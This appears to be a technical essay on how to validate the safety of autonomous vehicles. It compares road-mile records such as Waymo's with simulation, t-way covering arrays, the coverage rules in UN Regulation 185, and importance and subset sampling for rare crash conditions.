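Two critics quoted by Axios go further. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the American road-safety regulator, calls it hubris to use simulated data both to build world models and to validate them. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University asks where the ground truth is when one AI system tests another. Waymo answered with its road record, which then covered 127 million driverless miles. That record shows that a car developed with heavy use of simulation can drive well on real roads, but not that the simulator predicts crash rates correctly. Where the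 company has enough real miles, it doesn't need a simulated crash rate.

### What the road record adds

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in and around five American cities. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |
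| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |

The top row is based on about 3 crashes, where the human rate would have produced about 58. Even with so few crashes, the 95% upper limit is 0.029 per million miles, a seventh of the human rate. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a large difference, with 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026).

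In real miles, driving conditions occur in their natural combinations, an advantage no simulator can match. If rain in San Francisco lowers grip, shortens visibility and slows the perception software at once, it does so as often in the recorded miles as in the service itself. Engineers don't have to fit a copula to these effects, or even know that they are linked. The brakes and tyres are also real, so no modelling error can hide a crash.

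Deaths are still too rare to compare in this way. Waymo's mileage has almost reached RAND's 275 million, but that figure assumes nobody dies. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Waymo's table also combines deaths with serious injuries.

The record also comes too late for some decisions. Kalra and Paddock thought it was impossible to drive that far before releasing the cars to the public, and Waymo accumulated most of its miles by carrying passengers. Waymo calls the data retrospective and uses a separate process, which includes simulation, to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release.

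### Snow, storms and motorway speeds

A road record covers only the conditions the cars drove in. Waymo notes that its data contain no appreciable snowfall, because the cities in the comparison get hardly any. Its human benchmark also excludes freeways. The car in the braking example drives at 25 m/s (56 mph). At 22 m/s, none of the eight combinations causes a crash. A good record on city streets is therefore weak evidence about this kind of failure.

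Waymo has driven in snow during testing. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) mentions tens of thousands of miles in places such as upstate New York and Michigan's Upper Peninsula, along with simulation and closed-course tests on ice. If the total were 50,000 miles without an injury crash, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 60 injury crashes per million miles, 16 times the human rate in the table above. Such driving can reveal faults and provide measurements for a simulator, but it is far too little to establish a crash rate.

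The worst weather also drops out of the record because Waymo stops driving in it. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several Waymo cars blocked traffic in San Francisco on 18 November 2026 because they could not get through flooded streets. Waymo then suspended the service because of heavy rain and local flooding, according to *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (CBS News, 2026). Five days later it paused service again, this time before the bad weather arrived (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026).

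This gives Waymo an advantage in the comparison, since human drivers keep driving in storms and their crashes there count toward the human rate, but the effect is probably small. If 1% of human miles fall in storms that triple the crash risk, leaving those miles out would lower the human rate by about 2%, which can't explain an 82% difference in injury crashes.

Pausing can also greatly reduce crashes, as the braking example shows. If the car never drives in storms, the three degradations are independent in the remaining miles. The crash rate then falls from 1,250 per billion miles to about 0.13, so the simulator's limit of 3 per billion is correct. But the pause has to prevent nearly all storm driving, and the cars that got stuck on 18 November were out before the pause began. If 1% of the storm miles still take place because the rain arrives before the decision to stop, the rate is about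 12.5 per billion, four times the limit.

### Putting frequencies into scenario tests

Zhao and colleagues look for a way to draw statistical conclusions from scenario tests as well as from miles. They borrow the idea of an *operational profile* from software engineering, the probability distribution of the inputs a program receives in use. Mile-based testing samples from this profile, or tries to, so it can estimate the car's reliability. Testers who use selected scenarios usually ignore the profile, which is fine for finding faults but leaves the remaining risk unknown, however many scenarios the car passes.

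Scenario tests can yield a crash rate if the tester adds the missing frequencies:

crash rate = Σ wᵢ · fᵢ

where wᵢ is the share of road miles that belong to scenario i and fᵢ is the crash rate measured in that scenario. In the braking example, a tester could simulate a million miles with all three conditions degraded. That is a thousandth of the billion-mile campaign, but it would produce about 1,000 crashes and measure f to within about 3%. The contribution to the road's crash rate then depends on w:

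| How the three degradations occur | Share of miles with all three (w) | Crashes per billion miles |
|---|---|---|
| Never together | 0 | 0 |
| Independently | 1 in 1 million | 1 |
| With the storm | 1 in 800 | 1,250 |
| Always together | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |

All four rows fit the same marginal distributions. Simulation can measure f, but w has to come from the road.

The frequencies also determine which faults are worth fixing first. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of use. Removing many such faults can improve safety less than removing one that causes failures often. Their models show that neither scenario-based nor mile-based testing is always better. A developer who trusted the independent draws would expect the braking crash once in a billion miles and might reasonably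 leave it for later, even though it could be the car's most urgent fault on the stormy road.

Simulated evidence can also reduce the number of real miles that a claim requires. RAND's calculation assumes nothing is known about the car before its first mile. A post on the *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* mailing list calls this unrealistic, because anyone developing a vehicle would take precautions that justify some confidence in advance. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) recounts that researchers responded to Kalra and Paddock by applying *conservative Bayesian inference*, which combines earlier evidence and safe miles without overstating safety.

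Suppose that design analysis and simulation justify 90% confidence that the death rate is at most 0.1 per 100 million miles, about a tenth of the human rate. To be conservative, the analyst assumes that the rate is exactly 0.1 if this is true, and only just above the human 1.09 if it is false, since that alternative is the hardest to rule out. After n miles without a death, the odds in favour of the good car are

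(0.9 / 0.1) · e^((1.09 − 0.1) · n / 100 million)

The odds reach 19 to 1, or 95%, after about 75 million miles instead of RAND's 275 million. If the earlier evidence justifies only 50% confidence, the same calculation requires 297 million miles, which is more than RAND's figure. The saving depends entirely on the starting confidence, and a billion simulated miles with the wrong mix of weather would not justify starting at 90%.

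## Can a coverage measure show that the combinations have been tested?

Sifakis dismissed a claim of billions of accident-free simulated miles because it came without coverage criteria. Software testers already measure coverage of input combinations by dividing the number of combinations their tests contain by the number that exist. In the braking example, this measure can show that the tests lack the one combination that causes a crash. But the tester has to count combinations of all three parameters, because tests can cover 100% of pairs without including that combination.

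### Four tests that contain every pair

Write each run of the example as three digits, for delay, friction and visibility in that order, where 1 means degraded and 0 means normal. The crash is then 111. A tester with time for only four runs might choose

000, 011, 101, 110

Together, these runs contain every pair of values. For example, friction and visibility are both normal in 000 and both degraded in 011. Visibility is degraded with normal friction in 101, and friction is degraded with normal visibility in 110. Delay and friction also appear in all four combinations, as do delay and visibility. The car stops in all four runs with at least 8 m to spare, and the tester never runs 111.

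*t-way coverage* is the share of all combinations of t parameter values that the tests contain. It is marginal coverage when t = 1 and joint coverage when t equals the number of parameters. The four runs have 100% one-way and two-way coverage but only 50% three-way coverage. A set of tests that contains every t-way combination is a *covering array* of strength t.

The runs 111, 100, 010 and 001 also contain every pair, and they include the crash. These are the only two sets of four runs that contain every pair. A program that picks one of them at random therefore finds the crash half the time, but reports 100% two-way coverage in both cases.

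The coverage strength the tester needs depends on the car's speed. At 30 m/s, any two degraded conditions cause a crash, so three of the original four runs would fail and two-way coverage would be enough.

*An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) defines covering arrays to exclude combinations that cannot occur. Its example is a program that must work with three operating systems, three browsers, two kinds of network and two databases. Two of the 36 combinations are impossible, and nine tests cover every possible pair. In a driving simulator, such a constraint could rule out surfaces whose dynamic friction exceeds their static friction. A wrong constraint is dangerous because the combinations it excludes are also removed from the total, so the tests can reach 100% coverage without including them.

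### How fast the number of combinations grows

If there are k parameters with v values each, the number of t-way combinations is

C(k, t) · vᵗ, where C(k, t) = k! / (t! (k − t)!)

C(k, t) is the number of ways to choose t parameters out of k, and each choice allows vᵗ combinations of values. The braking example has 3 × 4 = 12 pairs and 1 × 8 = 8 triples. A scenario with twenty parameters has many more:

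| t | Two values each | Four bands each | Ten bands each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 80 | 200 |
| 2 | 760 | 3,040 | 19,000 |
| 3 | 9,120 | 72,960 | 1.14 million |
| 4 | 77,520 | 1.24 million | 48.5 million |
| 6 | 2.48 million | 159 million | 38.8 billion |

The number of runs needed grows more slowly than the number of combinations, because every run contains one combination for each group of t parameters. With twenty parameters, a single run contains 1,140 triples. Eight well-chosen runs are enough to cover all 760 pairs in the first column. Full coverage takes at least vᵗ runs, since any one group of t parameters has that many combinations. With four bands per parameter, covering all triples therefore takes at least 64 runs, and with ten bands, covering all six-way combinations takes at least a million.

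Testers don't necessarily need a special algorithm to cover low-strength combinations. Independent random draws cover them well if every band is equally likely. About 710 such draws miss only about one of the 72,960 triples on average.

Random sampling does much worse if degraded values are rare. Take 10,000 independent runs of the braking example, with each parameter degraded 1% of the time. Every value of every parameter occurs, but on average the runs contain only 91% of the pairs and 74% of the triples. *Autonomous Systems*, a page by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a tool that measures the coverage of existing tests and lists the missing combinations. For these runs, there is a 99% chance that the list would include the triple 111. The tester could then add that combination in a single run instead of waiting for it to occur at random.

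### A filled cell can still hide the crash

So far, degraded friction has meant exactly 0.4. Real friction is continuous, so testers have to divide it into bands and count the bands they have covered. One run in a band may not represent the other friction values in it.

Suppose the tester cuts each range in the braking example into two equal bands. The worst cell contains delays of 1 to 1.5 seconds, friction of 0.4 to 0.6 and visibility of 100 to 125 m. At the centre of this cell, the car needs 95 m to stop and has 112.5 m, so it passes. Only about 7% of the cell lies in the failure region. One random run in each of the eight cells gives 100% three-way coverage, but there is about a 92% chance that no run crashes.

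With four bands per parameter there are 64 cells, and about 45% of the scenarios in the worst cell end in a crash. Finer bands make a filled cell better evidence, but covering arrays then need more tests. In a scenario with twenty parameters, going from two bands to four multiplies the number of triples of bands by eight.

Testers can also place the bands badly. If they split a friction range of 0.1 to 0.9 into two equal bands, friction coefficients of 0.15 and 0.45 count as the same value, though a car at 25 m/s needs three times the braking distance at 0.15.

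### NIST's interaction rule

A covering array of strength t will trigger any failure that depends on at most t parameters, as long as the array includes the values that cause the failure and no other parameter prevents it. To choose t, testers therefore need to know how many parameters failures usually depend on. According to NIST, all or nearly all failures involve no more than six parameters, so testing all five-way to seven-way combinations can provide high assurance.

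The evidence comes mainly from conventional software. According to Qin and colleagues, Kuhn and others analysed fault reports from several projects and found that testing every pair of values would have detected more than 70% of the faults, and testing every triple about 90%. Another study found that testing every combination of six values would detect nearly all faults.

Fault reports may overstate the rule, because they list only faults that somebody noticed. If each condition is rare and independent, a fault that needs eight of them will hardly ever appear in a report. That matters little for software whose rare conditions are independent, since users will rarely encounter the fault either. But on a road, a storm can bring many bad conditions at once, so an eight-factor fault could be much more common than we would expect from the reports.

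Also, 90% of faults is not 90% of failures, because some faults cause failures far more often than others.

### Does the rule hold for physics and learned perception?

In conventional software, failures often depend on only a few factors because they come from a few decisions in the code. For instance, a program may fail only when the browser is old and the network is slow, whatever the other settings are. Braking is different because many small losses can add up. In normal conditions, the car in the example stops with 97.7 m to spare. Suppose that ten minor conditions, such as worn tyres or a slight slope, each reduce that margin by 10 m. The car still stops in time with any nine of them but crashes with all ten. A covering array of strength six is not guaranteed to include a run with all ten, and the physics does not limit the number of contributing factors to six.

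A tester who records the room left in each run could still predict this crash without a ten-way test, as in the three-condition braking example, provided the room lost to each condition keeps adding up in the same way.

Learned perception raises a harder problem, because the relevant factors may not be among the parameters. NIST gives the example of a fatal crash in which a car in autonomous mode failed to cope with a white truck against a bright sky. It counts four factors (the truck's colour, the sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car), though an analyst could count the car's speed as a fifth. A tester could have found this combination before the crash only by including the truck's colour and the sky's brightness as parameters.

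Engineers also can't identify the relevant factors by examining the software. NIST explains that engineers in aviation test life-critical code by showing that every condition in every decision independently affects the outcome. This testing typically takes 85% or more of the software budget, and it doesn't work for a neural network, whose behaviour depends on connections learned from data rather than on decisions in code. Some researchers measure how many of the network's artificial neurons the tests activate, but NIST doubts that this has much to do with safety, so counting combinations of inputs may be the only measure left.

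NIST gives no fault statistics for automated vehicles, so its rule is a reasonable guess for them. Developers could check it by taking each of their own simulated crashes, returning one parameter at a time to its normal value, and counting how many of these changes prevent the crash. In the braking example, each of the three changes prevents the crash, so the failure has three factors. If nearly all crashes needed three factors or fewer, three-way testing would be well supported for that system and those parameters.

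### What t-way tests have found in driving systems

The published comparisons are encouraging but artificial. In one that NIST quotes, Klück, Li and colleagues (2023) tested automated driving functions with three-way covering arrays, search algorithms and random tests. The covering arrays revealed every type of fault in all the experiments, while the other two methods found some faulty behaviour but sometimes missed types of fault. NIST also quotes Birkemeyer, Pett and colleagues (2022), who inserted faults into a driver-assistance system and found that tests chosen for their interaction coverage caught them with far fewer scenarios. Inserted faults may be easier to trigger than a crash that depends on how several physical quantities add up.

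Covering arrays work best for parameters with a short list of values. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2019) combines them with a search algorithm to test a simulated car that has a camera, radar, lidar and a neural network that classifies objects in the camera images. Covering arrays handle discrete choices, such as the model of another vehicle, and the algorithm then searches for continuous values at which the car breaks a stated requirement. One possible requirement is that the perception system correctly classifies a vehicle within one second after it becomes visible to the lidar, which limits part of the braking delay.

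Tuncali and colleagues argue that testers have to simulate the whole car, because its motion and its sensors affect each other. A hard turn, for example, changes the effective range of sensors on the car's roof. A wrong classification in one image need not cause a crash if the car has time to correct it. Using a covering array to test the perception software alone could therefore turn up harmless failures and miss ones that only occur when the car brakes or turns.

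Qin and colleagues studied whether higher coverage scores indicate better tests for ordinary software. They scored 295,624 sets of tests for eight open-source projects with the common coverage measures, then compared the scores with the number of faults each set detected. Value combination coverage, the share of all possible t-way combinations of parameter values that the tests include, was a valid predictor of that number. Measures of how evenly the tests are spread over the input space generally took less computation. The best measure depends on the properties of the test set.

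This is good evidence that a test set with higher t-way coverage will usually find more faults than one with lower coverage. But we can't use a correlation across thousands of test sets to work out how many faults remain after running one of them. The projects also had no physical components such as tyres or cameras, so the correlation may not hold for driving.

### Coverage of a scenario database

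Many developers take their test cases from recorded traffic, so they also need to know whether the recordings cover the ODD. To measure this, de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, sort recorded cases into categories, such as a vehicle cutting in, and attach tags that describe further details. They then count the cases N for each tag in each category:

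coverage = Σ min(n, N) / (n × number of tags × number of categories)

Here n is the number of cases the developer wants for each tag in each category, and the sum runs over all tag-category pairs. Capping N at n prevents extra common cases from making up for missing rare ones.

The formula was applied to more than 40,000 km of driving filmed by drones at six places on German motorways. With 10 categories and 18 tags, coverage was 100% for n = 10, so every tag occurred at least ten times in every category. Coverage fell for larger n, mainly because two categories were rare. The tags described the type, position and motion of the surrounding vehicles, but could also include weather and lighting.

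Even with such tags, the formula would not measure joint coverage of weather conditions, because it pairs each tag with a category but not with the other tags. Suppose the tags are "slow braking", "slippery road" and "poor visibility", and the database contains three cases of an obstacle ahead, each with a different tag. Coverage is 100% for n = 1, although no two of the conditions occur together. A developer could add "slippery road in poor visibility" as a separate tag, but the number of combined tags grows in the same way as the number of t-way combinations.

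Another measure is the share of recorded moments that belong to at least one category, which was about 75% for the motorway data. In the remaining moments, there was no surrounding traffic or it fitted none of the ten categories. de Gelder and colleagues note that an extra category for driving with no vehicle ahead would raise the score to 100%. The measure is suitable for checking that the categories describe everything in the recordings. But because the score would rise without any new driving, it is not evidence that the recordings cover what happens on the road.

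They chose measures that can realistically reach 100%, so they reject kilometres driven and the number of simulated cases, which have no upper limit. They consider coverage of parameter values a promising addition, but warn that full coverage becomes impractical unless the number of parameters stays small. That limit excludes much of what the braking example needs. A measure that is easy to complete will tend to leave out high-order combinations, because these make completion hard.

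### Counting cells or weighing them

All of these scores count a combination as one unit, whether it occurs every day or once a century and whether it is harmless or deadly. A tester could instead weight each combination by how often it occurs on the road, or by how much it contributes to the crash rate. The choice makes an enormous difference for the two sets of four runs that contain every pair. The table uses the earlier storm, in which all three conditions are degraded in 1 of 800 encounters:

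| Measure | 000, 011, 101, 110 | 111, 100, 010, 001 |
|---|---|---|
| One-way coverage | 100% | 100% |
| Two-way coverage | 100% | 100% |
| Three-way coverage | 50% | 50% |
| Share of encounters covered | 98% | 2% |
| Share of crashes covered | 0% | 100% |

No unweighted score distinguishes the two sets. Weighting by frequency does, but it gives a higher score to the set that misses the crash, because that set includes run 000, which alone represents nearly 98% of encounters.

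Weighting combinations by frequency still gives an upper limit on the crash rate. If the car would pass every time in the combinations the tester has covered, it can crash only in the others. The first set leaves out about 2% of encounters, so the crash rate is at most about 2%. After runs of every combination except 111, the limit is 0.125%, which equals this car's crash rate. A useful safety claim would need a far smaller untested share, and the tester needs the joint distribution to calculate that share.

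Weighting by crashes gives the most relevant score, but the tester would have to know where the crashes are before running the tests. If a simple model of the danger exists, the tester can use it to approximate the weights. For example, the stopping-distance formula can rank all eight combinations by the room left, and it puts 111 first.

An advantage of unweighted counting is that it doesn't require knowing how often fog and slow braking coincide. A full three-way array includes 111 whether that combination occurs in 1 of 800 encounters or 1 in a million. This makes t-way coverage useful for finding failures even when the assumed joint distribution is wrong, though you can't calculate a crash rate from the score alone.

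### The first global rules for automated vehicles

Regulators have now made coverage part of the approval process. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted what The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous vehicles. The forum held two votes on identical sets of rules because the rules belong to two international agreements with different members, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

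UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members accept each other's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States. The regulation has no direct force in those countries. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, each country goes through its own process to adopt all or part of such a regulation, or notifies the forum if it can't.

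Reports differ on when the rules take effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave "roughly one month", while the secretary of the responsible working party told AFP to expect January 2027. The legal notice supports January. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified the members of the 1958 agreement that Regulation No. 185 will be considered adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. It would then enter into force the same day, about 30 January 2027, so as of early December 2026 it is still formally a draft. Blocking it would take objections from 13 of the 62 members, and the June vote was unanimous.

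The rules set no minimum level of coverage. The law firm Sidley's analysis of the draft, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), explains that they don't prescribe a single performance threshold and centre instead on a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough to sell.

Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes Regulation No. 185, which requires manufacturers to explain how their choice of scenarios provides "reasonable coverage of the ODD and its boundaries" and to state the "methodology, metrics, and targets" behind that judgement. Manufacturers must also use appropriate techniques to explore the parameter space. Assessors check whether simulation, track tests and road tests together cover enough to support the safety case. An annex allows manufacturers to measure coverage of both the input scenarios and the driving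 abilities the vehicle demonstrates.

Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, so it has an interest in reading the regulation strictly. Its claim that under the regulation "miles driven is not evidence" goes further than any paragraph it quotes, and road tests are one of the three sources of evidence that the assessors consider. The quoted paragraphs do support its narrower point that a manufacturer can't simply report a large number of simulations.

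### Does any of this require joint coverage?

None of the paragraphs Foretellix quotes mentions pairs, triples or other combinations of physical parameters. The manufacturer proposes the measure and the target, and the assessor judges whether the result is reasonable. A manufacturer could propose to test every band of friction and every band of visibility separately. An assessor might accept this as "reasonable coverage", but could use the phrase about exploring the parameter space as a good argument against it.

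Even a careful assessment of ODD coverage may miss the braking delay. Friction and visibility belong to the ODD because they are conditions of the road and weather, but the delay is a property of the car. The regulation also requires tests with failures, such as a broken sensor or computer, but software that takes a second longer to recognise an obstacle in rain has not necessarily failed in this sense. A manufacturer might therefore cover all the weather conditions and failures without testing heavy rain together with slow perception.

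A guidance document will explain how to apply the rules, and its drafts address coverage more directly. On 30 April 2026, one of the European Commission's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposals listed four items for judging coverage: the operational environment, the vehicle's driving abilities, the types of scenario and compliance with traffic rules. Assessors can also consider how these items depend on one another, and according to a footnote, no single item can robustly document coverage. This is a step towards joint coverage because it links weather to manoeuvres. But friction and visibility both fall under the operational environment, so a manufacturer could examine all the links among the four items without combining friction with visibility.

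A second European Commission proposal of the same date encourages manufacturers to explain their choice of scenarios and justify the total number. It also removes references to statistical methods for judging sample size.

The most useful proposal for the braking example is *ADS* (2026), from the engineering association SAE. It would let assessors name situations missing from a manufacturer's evidence and request further tests, as well as variations in initial conditions, parameter ranges or assumptions about the environment. An assessor who saw only the runs 000, 011, 101 and 110 could then ask for 111. But the assessor would have to notice that 111 was missing, and the proposal doesn't require manufacturers to report coverage of combinations.

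The guidance will probably arrive after the regulation it explains. According to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), the UN forum could adopt the guidance in March 2027, about two months after Regulation No. 185 is due to enter into force. Changes to the regulation itself will take longer. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, lists a second phase of work that starts in The Hague on 7 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver draft amendments. The topics for that phase include the safety case and the description of the ODD.

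An earlier UN regulation, No. 157 from 2021, covers automated lane keeping and proposes simulated scenarios in which a model of a human driver sets the benchmark. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, by de Gelder and Op den Camp, reports that the regulation gives three examples without specifying their parameters, and that the choice of parameters has a significant influence. If the rules leave both the parameters and the coverage measure to the manufacturer, two companies can report 100% coverage for very different amounts of testing.

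The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) introduced the EU's own approval rules for fully automated vehicles. The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) has published guidance on these rules, with an appendix on scenario generation and coverage. An addendum by Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, deals with approval tests and the ODD. Both documents interpret the law and can't add a duty of joint coverage to it. The French transport ministry has come closer to joint coverage. DGITM's *Safety demonstration of automated road transport systems (ARTS)* (2022) recommends combining several axes of description to build scenarios that cover as many driving situations as possible, but this method isn't binding either.

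The standard ISO 34505, published in Britain as BSI's *Road vehicles. Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2025), describes how to evaluate scenarios and turn them into test cases. Its criteria include frequency, criticality and complexity, as well as coverage of requirements and of the operational domain. But the scope that BSI publishes does not specify a strength t or mention joint coverage of physical parameters, and ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

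## How can a simulator be steered towards rare dangerous conditions?

A tester who notices that the combination 111 is missing can add it in one run. Finding and adding missing combinations is harder when there are twenty parameters or when the parameters are continuous, and the tester can't estimate the crash rate from crashes set up deliberately. *Importance sampling* helps with both problems. The sampler draws dangerous conditions much more often than they occur on the road, and the tester then weights each crash to correct for this and estimate the true rate.

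### How the weights work

Let p(x) be how often the combination x occurs on the road, and q(x) how often the sampler draws it. I(x) is 1 if the car crashes in x and 0 if it doesn't. The crash rate is

P(crash) = Σ p(x) · I(x)

Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

P(crash) = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · I(x)

The right-hand side is an average over draws from q, so a tester can estimate it from n steered runs:

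P(crash) ≈ (1/n) · Σ w(xᵢ) · I(xᵢ), where w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

If the sampler draws a combination 100 times too often, each crash in it counts as a hundredth of a crash. The estimate is right on average as long as q gives some probability to every combination in which the car can crash. An early application to driving, *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016), defines the weight with the joint density of all the parameters.

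Take the braking example on the road with storms, where all three degradations coincide in 1 of 800 encounters, and assume that the car crashes whenever they do. The tester draws each degraded state in half of the runs, independently of the others. Then

q(111) = 0.5³ = 0.125

w(111) = 0.00125 / 0.125 = 0.01

A thousand runs contain about 125 crashes, so the estimate is 125 × 0.01 / 1,000 = 0.00125, which is correct. Its relative error is √(0.875/125), or about 8%. Plain sampling from the true joint distribution would need about 114,000 runs to be as precise.

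| Sampler | Weights | Runs | Crashes | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, true joint distribution | None | 114,000 | 143 | 1 in 800 (± 8%) |
| Steered | True joint distribution | 1,000 | 125 | 1 in 800 (± 8%) |
| Steered | Independence | 1,000 | 125 | 1 in 1 million (± 8%) |

The steered sampler draws the parameters independently, which does no harm because only p has to match the distribution on the road. In the last row, the tester calculates the weights as if the degradations were independent on the road too. Each crash then gets a weight of 0.000001 / 0.125 = 0.000008, and the estimate is 1,250 times too low. The reported error is still 8%, so it doesn't reveal the mistake. The usual check that the weights of all runs average about 1 doesn't reveal it either, because they do so for any p that adds up to 1.

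So a tester can find the failure region without knowing the joint distribution, but can't calculate how often failures occur. If someone later measures how often the three conditions coincide, the tester can recalculate the weights of the existing runs without repeating the simulations.

### Learning where to look

The tester could pick 50% for each parameter because the stopping-distance formula shows which combination is worst. Usually the sampler has to learn which combination is worst. An ideal sampler would draw only crashing cases, in proportion to how often they occur. Every weight would then equal the crash rate, so a single run would give that rate exactly, but the tester would already need to know the rate to build such a sampler.

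The *cross-entropy method* approaches this ideal in rounds. Each round runs a batch of cases, selects the most dangerous few per cent, and adjusts the sampler to produce more cases like them. Suppose the first batch contains 1,000 encounters from the stormy road, about one of which is a crash. Among the ten encounters with the least room left, visibility is poor in about 87%, friction is low in 38% and the delay is long in 38%. A sampler that adopts these percentages produces the crash in 0.87 × 0.38 × 0.38, or 13%, of the next batch. It can learn this quickly only because the tester records the room left, since a record of pass or fail would have given it only about one crash to learn from.

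The best-known driving study, *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018), simulated a 2 km stretch of a Californian motorway with five other cars that imitated recorded drivers. The sampler could adjust about 500 quantities, including the cars' starting positions and speeds and 404 weights in the neural network that drove them. The sampler learned to box in the car under test and to make the cars behind it about 20% faster. It produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling, where danger meant a very short time to collision.

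That gain is much smaller than the hundredfold gain in the braking example, and it doesn't count the runs the sampler learned from. For the first driving system tested, the sampler learned from 500,000 runs before the 100,000 runs that produced the estimate. At the strictest threshold, the standard error was 8.9 per million. Judging by the longest campaign of plain sampling, 600,000 plain runs would have given about 4.6 per million, so steering the simulator was less precise for the same number of runs. Steering was worthwhile for the second system, which drove by camera and took about 15 times as long to simulate. The sampler learned from only 20,000 runs of that system, and the standard error was less than half that of plain sampling.

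O'Kelly and colleagues stress that the estimated probability is meaningful only if the distribution of normal traffic can be estimated. In their own model, each car's starting position, heading and speed are drawn from separately chosen distributions, and friction and visibility don't vary. They also argue that steering still finds dangerous scenarios when the estimated distribution of normal traffic is inaccurate, and the braking example confirms this. In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) later applied adaptive importance sampling to OpenPilot, Comma AI's commercial driving software.

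Learning a good sampler often takes more computation than estimating the risk with it. *Transfer Importance Sampling* (2022) lists one study that used 40,000 runs to find a good sampler and only 2,928 to estimate the risk. Testers can reduce this computation by learning the sampler in a faster, cruder simulator, because only the simulator that produces the final estimate has to reproduce the risk accurately. In the braking example, testers could choose the sampler using the stopping-distance formula and use the full simulator only for the last thousand runs.

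### Reaching a rare crash in steps

*Subset simulation* splits a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (2015) explains it with coins: ten heads in a row are rare, but each head, given the ones before, has probability 1/2. For the car, the chain could be less than 60 m of room left, then less than 40 m, and so on down to a crash:

P(crash) = P(F₁) · P(F₂ | F₁) · … · P(crash | Fₘ₋₁)

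The algorithm sets the levels itself. It might run 1,000 cases from the road's distribution and place the first level so that the worst 100 lie beyond it. Then it makes small random changes to those 100 cases until it has 1,000 cases beyond the level, and repeats the procedure. If a tenth of the cases pass each level, the algorithm reaches a probability of one in a million at the sixth level, after about 5,500 runs. If the runs were independent, the relative error would be 23%, and plain sampling would need about 18.5 million runs to match it. In practice the error is larger, because each new case resembles the one it came from.

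Subset simulation still needs the joint distribution, even though it uses no weights. Before accepting a changed case, the algorithm compares how common the original and changed cases are, and it usually rejects a change that makes the case much rarer. If this comparison treats the parameters as independent, the algorithm will find the braking crash but estimate its rate at one in a million.

*From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of research on testing automated vehicles, describes a study that learned the distribution of scenarios from real traffic and then applied subset simulation. Practitioners told the reviewers that they used similar techniques in their own testing, but that large numbers of parameters were a key limitation. *Efficient Injury Risk Assessment for Automated Driving Systems Using Subset Simulation* (Gyllenhammar, 2025) adapts subset simulation so that the same runs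 estimate the probabilities of several levels of injury. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) applies a related method to violations of a formal safety rule, using a series of increasingly strict thresholds.

### Searching with very few runs

A few thousand runs are too many if each takes hours. *Bayesian subset simulation* (2016) describes ordinary subset simulation as inapplicable in that case and combines it with a statistical model that approximates the simulator.

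*Bayesian optimisation* uses such a model to search for failures. The model is usually a Gaussian process, which predicts the outcome of every untested combination and gives the uncertainty of each prediction. The algorithm next runs a combination where the predicted outcome is dangerous or the uncertainty is high, then refits the model with the result added.

Awasthi, Imran and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function*, tested a motion planner that overtakes or follows a slower car. They first varied two speeds and a distance, then added the car's position in its lane, side wind and a friction coefficient from 0.2 to 0.8. The planner does not account for wind or friction. Runs failed when either the car left the road or the planner found no solution at the start. They report that their Bayesian optimization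 search found both kinds of failure with up to two orders of magnitude fewer runs than the 19,800 in a full grid.

The failures in this comparison aren't rare, which makes the search look better than it should. The car left the road in 31% of the grid's cases, and the planner found no solution in 3.6%. Random draws from the grid would find both kinds of failure after about 28 runs on average, and the search made 30 runs before any steering began. The study is therefore weak evidence about failures that occur once in a million runs.

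Steering can do worse than random sampling. With three parameters and at most 150 runs, a greedy search that stayed close to the worst result so far found both kinds of dangerous condition in only 5 of 10 attempts, whereas 150 random draws from the grid have a less than 1% chance of missing either kind. A search that explored more widely found both kinds every time.

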